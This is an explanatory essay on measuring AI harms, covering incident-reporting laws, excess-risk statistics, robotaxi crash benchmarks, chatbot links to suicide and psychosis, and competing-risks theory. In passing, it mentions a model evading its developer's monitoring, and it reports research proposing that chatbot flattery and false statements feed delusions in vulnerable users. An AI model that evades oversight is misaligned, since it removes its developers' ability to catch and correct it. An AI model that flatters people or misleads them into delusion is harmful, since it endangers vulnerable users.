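New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Act covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first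 state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could compare a company's internal logs with its filed reports to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

None of the invented bank's 200 cloned-voice losses would meet California's definition. A single suicide after a chatbot's harmful reply probably wouldn't either, unless a regulator treated the reply as a loss of control. The laws should be more useful for events inside AI companies that no journalist could see, such as a model evading its developer's monitoring. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the California nor the New York law requires public disclosure, so outside researchers may never see the individual reports. Reports under the EU's Article 73 also go to authorities and not to the public.

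Reporting duties in other industries have a similar bias towards severe harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that mandatory reporting generally applies to events such as deaths and serious injuries. Such events are a small share of safety incidents. In one hospital study, fewer than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none.

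A vague definition can also help companies avoid reporting. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the defect it had denied. Several states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. The California definition allows similar arguments because a developer has to judge whether a deception "materially" increased a catastrophic risk.

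Reporting laws can also change the harm itself. Wei and Heim cite a study that found consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Breach reports could have risen over the same period because the law required them, and anyone who judged the law by those reports might have thought it had made things worse. Consumer complaints were a better measure because the reporting requirement did not apply to consumers.

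Near-complete reporting is possible when an event is easy to recognise and many people can report it. By one estimate, the US aviation authority receives reports of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, through a central system and at least ten others. Some harms from AI are harder to recognise than a bird strike, since someone deceived by a cloned voice may never learn that the voice was a copy.

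Adding a question about AI to the forms of existing outcome registries would help analysts estimate AI's share of a harm more than any of the new state laws would. The registries would collect AI losses and background losses under the same rules, which should bring the ratio a/b much closer to one. A "don't know" box would separate victims who had ruled out AI from those who could not tell, so analysts could calculate bounds on AI's share.

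## Estimating AI's share from the excess over background

Adding a question about AI to a registry's form helps only if people can answer it. An analyst can avoid cause labels by counting all harm among people exposed to AI and subtracting the harm they would have suffered without the exposure, which leaves the excess. Graunt used this method to estimate the plague deaths missing from the 1625 count, and governments still use it to count excess deaths after heatwaves and epidemics.

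Suppose, in a second invented example, that users of a chatbot suffer 60 harms of some kind per 100,000 person-years and comparable non-users suffer 50. The excess is 10 per 100,000 person-years, or one sixth of the users' harms. The analyst can calculate this without deciding what caused any of the 60, but needs to know the rate of harm users would have had without the chatbot. The non-users' rate of 50 is only an estimate of that.

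### Excess hazard and relative survival

Cancer researchers use the excess because they distrust the causes on death certificates. A patient may die of heart failure after a cancer drug damaged the heart, or walk in front of a car after losing an eye to a tumour, and a doctor could reasonably record either death as unrelated to cancer. B. W. Brown and colleagues reported in 1993 that patients in a large US cancer registry died of supposedly unrelated causes 1.37 times as often as the general population. Smoking may explain some of the difference, since it causes heart disease as well as cancer, but some of the deaths were probably due to the cancer or its treatment.

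If 10 in every 100 patients die within a year, compared with 1 in every 100 similar people without cancer, the excess is 9 per 100. In terms of hazards,

h(t) = h₀(t) + x(t),

where h is the hazard observed among the patients, h₀ is the hazard expected without cancer, and x is the excess hazard. Relative survival is the patients' observed survival divided by their expected survival, which here is 0.90/0.99, or 91 per cent. Because survival is e to the power of minus the cumulative hazard, the division cancels the expected hazard and leaves only the excess:

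R(t) = S(t) / S₀(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ x(u) du).

Unlike a cause-specific hazard, which is based on a count of recorded events such as cloned-voice losses and so cannot fall below zero, an excess hazard can be negative. This happens whenever an exposure prevents more harm than it causes.

### Where the expected figure comes from

The easiest comparison is with the general population, but it underestimates the excess once an exposure is common, because the population then includes many exposed people. If half of all people used the invented chatbot, the general rate would be 55 per 100,000, and users would appear to have an excess of 5 instead of 10.

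Matching each user with a non-user of the same age, sex and medical history avoids this problem, but an analyst can match people only on what the records contain. For example, the records are unlikely to show that someone's marriage has just ended. That person may start talking to a chatbot at night, but would be at higher risk even without it.

A staggered roll-out allows a comparison between regions. Suppose a company releases the chatbot in some regions a year before others. Harm rises from 48 to 58 per 100,000 in the early regions and from 47 to 49 in the late ones over the same period. Subtracting the rise of 2 from the rise of 10 gives an excess of 8 per 100,000. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the regions and any shock that hit them all equally. The estimate is too high if harm was already rising faster in the regions the company chose for the early release.

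Random assignment removes all these differences on average, which is why the invented bank would give its voice-blocking service to a random half of its customers. Researchers can randomly offer or encourage access to a chatbot, but some people will ignore the offer and others will use a rival product. The two groups' use then differs less than the researchers intended, which makes any effect look smaller.

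An analyst can also compare the same people during periods of heavy chatbot use and at other times. Suppose 280 users had a mental health crisis during a year, and each used the chatbot heavily for a quarter of that year. If 100 crises fell in the periods of heavy use and 180 in the rest, the rate during heavy use was (100/0.25)/(180/0.75) = 1.67 times the rate at other times. Childhood, genes and personality cannot explain this difference, because they are the same in both periods. A worsening illness could, since it may lead to both the heavy use and the crisis. This design is especially hard to apply to suicide, because there are no later months to compare.

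### Excess harms and caused harms

In the invented example, users had 10 more harms per 100,000 person-years than expected. The chatbot could have caused 25 harms and prevented 15, for instance by encouraging some users to hurt themselves and persuading others to see a doctor. The excess therefore may not equal the number of harms it caused.

| Invented case, per 100,000 person-years | Expected harms | Prevented by AI | Caused by AI | Observed harms | Share of observed harms that AI caused |
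|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents nothing | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| AI helps some users | 50 | 15 | 25 | 60 | 42% |
| AI prevents every expected harm | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 100% |

Comparing the two rates cannot distinguish these cases. The last one is far-fetched, but it shows that when the excess is 10, AI could have caused anywhere from 10 to all 60 of the harms.

In 1988, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished the excess fraction, which is one sixth here, from the etiologic fraction, which is the share of exposed cases that the exposure helped to cause. The two can differ even if the exposure never prevents anything. Suppose that AI adds 10 harms and also brings forward 20 of the 50 expected ones, so that people who would have been harmed in October are harmed in March. The count for the year is still 60 and the excess is still 10, but AI helped to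 cause 30 of the harms. Likewise, when a cloned-voice caller emptied the customer's account at noon, two hours before a thief arrived with her password, AI caused her loss but did not add to the day's total.

Harms that AI brings forward show up as an excess if the analyst looks early enough, in this example at the end of June. By December the expected harms have caught up and the excess is gone. For deaths, the excess over a long enough period is always zero, because everybody dies eventually.

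The excess of 10 is still the right figure for a regulator who wants to know how many fewer people would have been harmed that year without the chatbot, but a harmed user can't use it to determine whether the chatbot was responsible.

### The probability of causation in court

In most civil cases a claimant has to show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the injury. Where the evidence is statistical, some US courts have turned this into a test on the relative risk, RR, which is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. They treat

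(RR − 1) / RR

as the probability of causation, and it exceeds one half when RR is more than 2. In the invented example RR is 60/50, or 1.2, and the formula gives one sixth. Every claimant would lose, although AI caused 42 per cent of the harms in the second row of the table and all of them in the third.

Greenland and Robins objected that the formula gives the excess fraction, which equals the average probability of causation only if the exposure never prevents a harm or brings one forward. Otherwise the true probability is higher. An unbiased relative risk above 2 therefore supports a typical claimant's case, but one below 2 does not show that the exposure probably did not cause the harm.

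Claimants also differ in how much AI raises their risk. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 users are unusually vulnerable and have 15 harms where 5 were expected, while the other 90,000 have the expected 45. The formula gives two thirds for the vulnerable users, whose relative risk is 3, and zero for the rest, whose relative risk is 1. One sixth is the average over all 60 harms and applies to neither group.

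### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis suit the excess method unusually well. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, companies must report certain crashes, whatever their cause, if the automated driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A robotaxi that another driver hits at a red light therefore counts the same as one that runs the light. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the crash counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure. But Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily.

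Data on human drivers' crashes come from police records, which leave out most minor ones, but until June 2025 self-driving car companies had to report almost any contact that caused damage. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known branding. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent.

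Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, excluding motorways. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. At the human rate Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the excess is minus 139. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than human drivers did, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes, which hardly changes the ratio.

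The confidence interval allows for chance in the 64 crashes but not for the judgement about which crashes to count, which matters far more.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Ratio to the 203 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Every eligible crash without a human driver | 372 | 1.83 |
| Police would "yes" or "maybe" have heard of it | 64 | 0.32 |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.12 |

The top row is unfair to Waymo because it includes Waymo crashes as minor as a scratched bumper but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues think their count is conservative, partly because only 68 per cent of their "yes" crashes had any recorded police involvement. But so did 42 per cent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 per cent of the "no" crashes. Across all 736 crashes, that comes to about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's 372 driverless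 crashes gives about 83 with police involvement and a ratio of about 0.41, which is still a large reduction.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, paid for the study and employs its authors. The study is more independent than Waymo's own research, but not entirely separate from it, because it uses Waymo's mileage data and Teoh and Kidd worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

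For crashes with an injury, Teoh and colleagues found a ratio of 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), from 14 crashes where about 74 were expected. Injury severity was unknown in another seven, and counting them all as injury crashes would raise the ratio to 0.28. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 robotaxis, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured how much this matters among crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. Counting only occupied robotaxis raises the first figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. That part should be removed from a comparison of driving skill but kept in a comparison of injuries, because an empty car does spare people from injury.

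Jang's method can also compare driverless cars with human drivers without mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. It assumes that cars that spend more time on the road are hit from behind more often, and uses those crashes as a stand-in for exposure. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle struck them (interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers. Without the dominant operator, the ratio for driverless cars was 0.14 (0 to 0.45). If robotaxis are hit from behind more often because they brake abruptly, the method makes them look safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues found some evidence against this: per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 0.60 times as often as human drivers were (0.35 to 1.03).

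AI incident databases are a poor substitute for these crash reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides vehicle incidents in the AIID by the autonomous miles driven in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, close to a national figure of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million for human drivers. As the researchers acknowledge, the similarity means little. The incidents include near misses and events outside California. The 2.1 figure also counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using crashes as the benchmark for a fleet makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

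### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark (183 where 1,024 were expected) and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death (3 where 58 were expected). If the benchmark is exactly right, the range due to chance is about 79 to 85 per cent for crashes with a reported injury and 85 to 99 per cent for those with a serious injury or death.

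Besides accounting for mileage, a valid comparison needs a benchmark that matches the roads and conditions, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out. Waymo weights its human injury rate towards the streets where its cars drive most, and raises it on the assumption that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without this increase, the overall reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The next table compares Waymo's benchmarks, without the increase, with the human rates in the insurers' study.

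| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Without the reporting adjustment | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two crash rates agree closely for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the crowded streets where it picks up passengers. If Waymo had used their rate, with the same allowance for unreported crashes, its reduction in San Francisco would be 64 per cent instead of 90. Waymo's choice seems better here because it compares cars on the same streets, but the choice of area changes the estimate by far more than the confidence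 interval suggests.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison of liability claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Against recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. Claims don't capture all crashes, though, because they depend partly on who was liable.

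Critics have argued that Waymo should be compared with professional drivers. In July 2026, a transport research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans announced that Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was one and a half times that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argued that robotaxis would replace these drivers. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's crash data. Even before the retraction, the result was weak because it rested on 3 Waymo crashes and 16 in New York. With so few crashes, a ratio of 1.5 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.

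One of the three crashes involved an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes how a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit the queue and pushed another car into the Waymo. Leaving this crash out would reintroduce cause labels for Waymo only, because the human figures also include drivers who were sitting still when someone hit them. Such cases balance out over thousands of crashes, but when there are only three, a single chance event makes up a third of the total.

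The comparison with professional drivers still matters, because the expected harm should be the harm from the trips people would otherwise have taken, and many passengers would have taken an Uber. Waymo replies that no public data give both crashes and mileage for such drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's preliminary record "encouraging" but says companies should make this comparison before they get a licence.

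Deaths are still too rare to tell whether Waymo reduces them. The safety researcher Philip Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles. In the human data from Teoh and colleagues, about 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles were in fatal crashes. At that rate, about 6 Waymo vehicles would be expected to be in fatal crashes over the company's 271 million miles. If Waymo halved the risk, the expected number would be 3, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 3 or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. Over a billion miles, the expected numbers would be 22 at the human rate and 11 at half the risk, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 11 or fewer less than 1 per cent of the time.

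### Chatbots, suicide and psychosis

Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides that followed long conversations with their products. To tell whether there are more such deaths than expected, an analyst needs to know how many chatbot users would die by suicide anyway. The US rate has recently been about 14 per 100,000 people a year. If 100 million Americans use a chatbot every week and it has no effect on them, about 14,000 of them will die by suicide within a year, or 270 a week, and most will have used a chatbot within days of their death. With the 243 million weekly users that Mengesha and colleagues estimate, there would be about 34,000 deaths a year. For psychosis, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled research from many countries in 2019 and found about 27 new cases per 100,000 person-years, which would mean 27,000 a year among 100 million users.

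Even hundreds of deaths after chatbot use are therefore compatible with chatbots having either no effect on the total or a serious one. If chatbots raised the risk by 5 per cent, 700 of 14,700 deaths would be extra, but the dates of the deaths would not show which ones. A transcript may be strong evidence about an individual death, but we cannot estimate the excess by counting such transcripts.

People who discuss suicide with a chatbot cannot simply be compared with other users, because they were already at much higher risk before the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation* puts ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 at 700 million, so the 0.15 per cent who express suicidal thoughts to it in a given week are about a million people. This group would have a large excess of deaths even if every conversation had helped, just as psychiatric patients have a high suicide rate although treatment prevents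 some deaths.

Case reports raise the same difficulty. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed and treated his psychosis. The chatbot may have worsened his illness but cannot have started it. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause, and called for long-term population studies.

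In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally propose that a chatbot's flattery and false statements feed delusions in people who are already vulnerable. If they are right, the harm falls on a small group, whose risk could double or triple with little change in the average across all users. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reviews 35 studies and finds repeated reports of delusions, dependency and suicidality. The studies include a 2005 experiment on people's relationships with computer characters and a 2018 study in which an app seemed to reduce distress, and they cannot show how often users become ill.

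Some controlled research exists on milder outcomes. Surveys suggest that heavier chatbot use goes with worse mental health, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes, but unhappy people may simply use chatbots more. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 people, randomly assigning the type of chatbot and the type of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so that comparison was not randomised. Everyone also had a chatbot, so the experiment could not measure the effect of having one. In another 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Symptoms of depression fell more in the group with access than among people on a waiting list. Because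 Therabot was designed for therapy and used under supervision, the trial is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, but it makes it plausible that some chatbots prevent harm as well as cause it.

Neither trial could have detected an effect on suicide. At the ordinary rate, 981 people would have about 0.01 suicides in four weeks.

Health records cover far more people. Sidse Olsen and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by reinforcing delusions. The study shows that clinicians see such cases, but it only counted cases attributed to chatbots. Staff mentioned chatbots only when the subject came up, and the researchers did not compare users with non-users. To estimate an excess, they would have needed a record of which patients used chatbots and when, including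 those who came to no harm.

### How large an effect has to be

If E harms are expected, chance makes the observed number vary by about √E in either direction. The true excess has to be about 2.8 × √E to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected at the usual 95 per cent level. The table applies this to suicide at 14 per 100,000, assuming the analyst knows the expected number exactly.

| Users followed for a year | Expected suicides | Smallest excess likely to show | As a rise in risk |
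|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 75% |
| 1 million | 140 | 33 | 24% |
| 10 million | 1,400 | 105 | 7.5% |
| 100 million | 14,000 | 331 | 2.4% |

The invented example fails this test. With 100,000 person-years in each group, the difference between 60 and 50 harms has a confidence interval from about −11 to 31. The analyst would need around 860,000 person-years in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 10 harms per 100,000 person-years.

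An excess is much easier to detect when the harm is rare. If an exposure causes ten cases of a condition that would normally occur once in the exposed population, doctors will notice without any statistics. But suicide, depression and fraud were common before AI, so an AI product can cause hundreds of cases without anyone noticing a change in the total.

More data reduces the error from chance but not the bias from comparing groups that already differ in risk. In the last row of the table, a rise of 2.4 per cent is detectable in principle. But if chatbot users are lonelier than non-users in some way the records miss, and this alone raises their risk by 10 per cent, the study will show an excess of 1,400 deaths, with a narrow margin of error, that chatbots did not cause.

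### When almost everyone is exposed

An analyst can compare users with non-users only while there are enough ordinary non-users. Once nearly everyone uses chatbots, the remaining non-users tend to be very old, very poor or offline for some other reason, so they make a bad comparison group. The analyst can still compare heavy users with light ones, but this measures only the effect of heavier use. It misses any harm that even light use causes, because both groups suffer it.

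Comparing the national suicide rate before and after chatbots arrived makes it hard to separate their effect from ordinary changes in the rate. The US rate fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and rose by about 4 per cent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If half the population used chatbots and those users' risk rose by 5 per cent, the national rate would rise by 2.5 per cent, which is smaller than either of those changes.

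An interruption to an AI service can help estimate its share of harm if it lasts long enough. Italy's regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in April 2023. Around 300 Italians die by suicide in a typical four weeks, so the total would have had to change by about 16 per cent to stand out from random variation. If one Italian in ten had been using ChatGPT, users' risk would have had to change by 160 per cent.

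Companies could create better comparisons by releasing a new version to randomly chosen users before everyone else. With 10 million people on each version for a year, and a way to link accounts to death records, researchers would probably detect a difference in suicide risk of about 11 per cent. They would learn whether the new version was safer than the old one, but not how many users would have died if they had never used a chatbot.

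## What removing AI would change

An analyst who estimates how many users would have died without chatbots has to describe a world that nobody has observed. A count of deaths by cause does not give that number. At the invented bank, 200 losses are labelled "cloned voice", but the voice contributed to only 160 of them, and only 100 pass the but-for test. Removing cloned voices might prevent fewer than 100 losses, because a fraudster who fails with one customer can ring another.

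### Bernoulli's world without smallpox

Daniel Bernoulli wanted to know how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox. His calculation was about inoculation, which meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with material from a smallpox sore. The illness was usually mild and left lifelong immunity, but it killed some people. According to *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002), colleagues read his paper to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in the spring of 1760. The full version came out in 1766, and *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) reprints most of it in English.

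He started from a table by the astronomer Edmond Halley, which showed how many people in Breslau survived to each age but not what killed the others. Halley began with 1,000 one-year-olds, and Bernoulli assumed that 1,300 births lay behind them. He then assumed that smallpox attacks one in eight of those who have not yet had it each year, and kills one in eight of those it attacks, whatever their age. If N(x) people are alive at age x, these assumptions imply that the number who have never had smallpox is

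s(x) = 8N(x) / (7e^(x/8) + 1).

On these figures, 137 of the 1,300 children catch smallpox in their first year and 17 die of it. Without smallpox, 1,017 would reach their first birthday instead of 1,000. Other diseases killed 133 of the 1,000 in the second year, so Bernoulli assumed that they would kill 135 of the 1,017. He repeated this calculation for each later year.

| Age | Alive with smallpox | Alive without smallpox | Gain | Smallpox deaths so far |
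|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,017.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 5 | 732 | 779.8 | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 661 | 728.4 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| 20 | 598 | 678.2 | 80.2 | 95.7 |
| 24 | 572 | 651.7 | 79.7 | 98.3 |

In the model, smallpox kills 98 people by age 24, but removing it leaves only 80 more alive at that age, because the other 18 die of other diseases. Counting deaths by cause therefore overstates the effect of removing smallpox by nearly a quarter, even though every death is labeled with the correct cause.

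Life expectancy at birth rose from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. If inoculating every newborn killed one in 200, which Bernoulli considered the worst case, life expectancy would still be 29 years 7 months.

The calculation depends on how many of the children spared from smallpox would die of other diseases. Bernoulli wrote that deaths from other diseases were "undoubtedly proportional to the number who live to this age", whether or not people had had smallpox. If smallpox tended to kill frail children, more of those spared would soon have died of something else, and the gain from removing smallpox would be smaller. Dietz and Heesterbeek call the independence of smallpox and other causes of death the model's key assumption and say recent evidence suggests it needs changing.

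### D'Alembert's objections

The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the paper at the Academy in November 1760. He objected that the chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it vary with age, and that nobody had the data to show how (Gosztonyi, 2021, *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*). He also denied that average length of life was the right basis for a decision. A man of thirty might refuse inoculation because he would risk dying within weeks to gain three or four years at the end of his life. This misreads the average, since most of the gain goes to people whom smallpox would have killed young. But d'Alembert was right that a father can reasonably decide differently from a state that gains if more children live, because he would be partly responsible if inoculation killed his son.

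*Faith Believes, Hope Expects* (2024) reports that few people rejected Bernoulli's model because of this criticism, although Condorcet and Laplace thought the criticism had merit. D'Alembert himself accepted that inoculation was beneficial. He wanted better data and thought that the families of people killed by inoculation should get compensation or a memorial medal, according to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018).

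Bernoulli complained to the mathematician Leonhard Euler about d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes" and said he had stopped reading him. He therefore missed a more general method. D'Alembert needed no theory of infection, only the death rate from the disease at each age. If S(t) is the share of people alive at age t and h₁ is the hazard of dying from the disease, the share alive without it is

S₀(t) = S(t) × exp(∫₀ᵗ h₁(u) du).

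Multiplying by the exponential cancels the disease's part of the total hazard. The method works for cancer or heart disease as well as for smallpox, but it too assumes that the causes are independent. Both men were estimating what statisticians now call net risk, the probability of a harm if one or more of its causes were removed.

### Hidden times

A later model makes the independence assumption easier to see. Suppose each bank customer has one date on which a cloned-voice caller would take her money if there were no other kind of fraud, and another on which a conventional fraudster would take it if there were no cloned voices. Statisticians call these dates latent failure times. The bank sees only the earlier date and the type of fraud. If a customer's dates are 3 May for a cloned voice and 20 August for a stolen password, the bank records a cloned-voice loss on 3 May and never learns about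 the August date.

In this model, if cloned voices were removed, the conventional fraud would occur on the August date. The net risk of conventional fraud therefore depends on how many cloned-voice victims have a second date, for conventional fraud, before the end of the year. The records cannot show this number, but it can be estimated by assuming independence, which gives those victims the same hazard of conventional fraud as everyone else.

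Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that the records cannot test this assumption. Whatever dates and labels the bank observes, some set of independent hidden times would produce exactly the same pattern. (*Heckman and Honoré (1989)*, a short summary of the problem, traces the result back to work by Cox in 1959.) The proof builds the independent times from the records:

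1. Calculate the two cause-specific hazards, h₁ for cloned voices and h₂ for other fraud.
2. Give each imaginary customer a cloned-voice date drawn from h₁ alone and, separately, a conventional date drawn from h₂ alone.
3. Record only the earlier date and its label.

An imaginary customer reaches time t without a loss if both dates are later than t. The chance of that is exp(−H₁(t)) × exp(−H₂(t)), which equals S(t), the probability that a real customer reaches t without a loss. Among those customers, the hazards are h₁ and h₂, as in the real records. Since S, h₁ and h₂ determine every risk the bank can observe, the imaginary records match the real ones even if the real dates are strongly dependent. Tsiatis warned researchers not to be reassured when a model that assumes independence fits their data, because some model of that kind always will.

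His worked example has two causes of death. The probability that the first hidden time is later than t₁ and the second later than t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂),

where the last term makes the times dependent. With the second cause gone, a share e^(−0.1t) of the population survives to time t, or 37 per cent at time 10. But the records would show a hazard of 0.1 + 0.02t for the first cause. Someone who assumed independence would turn this into a survival of exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), or 14 per cent. The arithmetic is faultless, and the answer is less than half the true one.

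Some statisticians reject hidden times. Allignol and colleagues mention the debate over whether a patient who has died of a heart attack still has, in some sense, a later date of death from another cause. A second date is less strange for fraud, since a customer can be defrauded twice. But her August date depends on what fraudsters do between now and then, so it isn't a fixed fact about her.

### The same records in different worlds

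If the two causes of loss are independent, removing cloned voices leaves the conventional hazard at 8 per 1,000 person-years. The one-year risk of a conventional loss rises from 0.7960 per cent to 1 − exp(−0.008), or 0.7968 per cent. Fewer than one customer in 100,000 would avoid a loss to a cloned voice but lose money in another way within the year.

Now suppose that without a voice clone, each of these fraudsters would have made an ordinary call to the same customer and succeeded. Removing the clones would then prevent none of the 1,000 losses. The bank's present records would be the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which is true.

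| Invented bank after removing cloned voices | One-year risk of a conventional loss | Customers spared per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No cloned-voice victim loses money in another way | 0.7960% | 199 |
| The two kinds of loss are independent | 0.7968% | 198 |
| Half the victims pay an ordinary caller | 0.8955% | 100 |
| All the victims pay an ordinary caller | 0.9950% | 0 |

The first and last rows are bounds Peterson published in 1976. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe them as sharp at each point in time, which means the records alone can't give a narrower range for the one-year risk.

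Assuming independence puts the estimate near one end of the possible range here, so it is not a neutral choice. When harms are rare, hardly any victim would also suffer a second, unrelated one in the same year. The standard formula for net risk therefore implies that removing AI would prevent nearly every loss labelled AI, which makes its estimate almost the same as the label count. Bernoulli's answer differed from his count of smallpox deaths only because other diseases killed so many children.

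Even the bounds assume that removing cloned voices does not change anyone's conventional date. If the fraudsters switched to password theft and robbed 300 other customers, the total would rise to 1,100. A measure that also stopped ordinary frauds could reduce the total below 800. Because the result depends on how cloned voices are removed, Prentice and colleagues wanted analysts to specify the method.

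### Total and direct effects

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines effects using explicit interventions instead of hidden dates. The total effect of a treatment on a harm is the difference in the harm's cumulative incidence between a world where everyone gets the treatment and one where nobody does, with competing events free to occur in both. The direct effect is the same difference with competing events eliminated in both worlds, so it compares two net risks.

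A total effect can mislead when the treatment changes the competing event. In an extreme example, a hormone treatment causes every patient to die of heart disease on the first day. The treatment then appears to protect against death from prostate cancer, because nobody lives long enough to die of it. Deaths in a real trial of high-dose oestrogen show a milder version of this pattern.

| Cause of death | Oestrogen (125 patients) | Placebo (127 patients) |
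|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 26 | 35 |
| Other causes | 63 | 54 |
| All causes | 89 | 89 |

The numbers are small, and chance could explain the differences. Still, someone who counted only prostate cancer deaths would conclude that the treatment prevented nine, even though the total number of deaths did not change. Young and colleagues recommend reporting effects on both the event of interest and the competing event.

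The total effect needs weaker assumptions. If researchers assign the treatment at random and nobody drops out, the trial's design is enough to identify it. The direct effect requires more even in a perfect trial:

- The records must include every factor that influences both the harm and the competing event. A customer's trust in strangers is such a factor, and the bank has no column for it.
- Among people with any given history, some must escape the competing event.
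- There must be a clear way to eliminate the competing event. Nobody can say what it would mean to abolish all conventional fraud.

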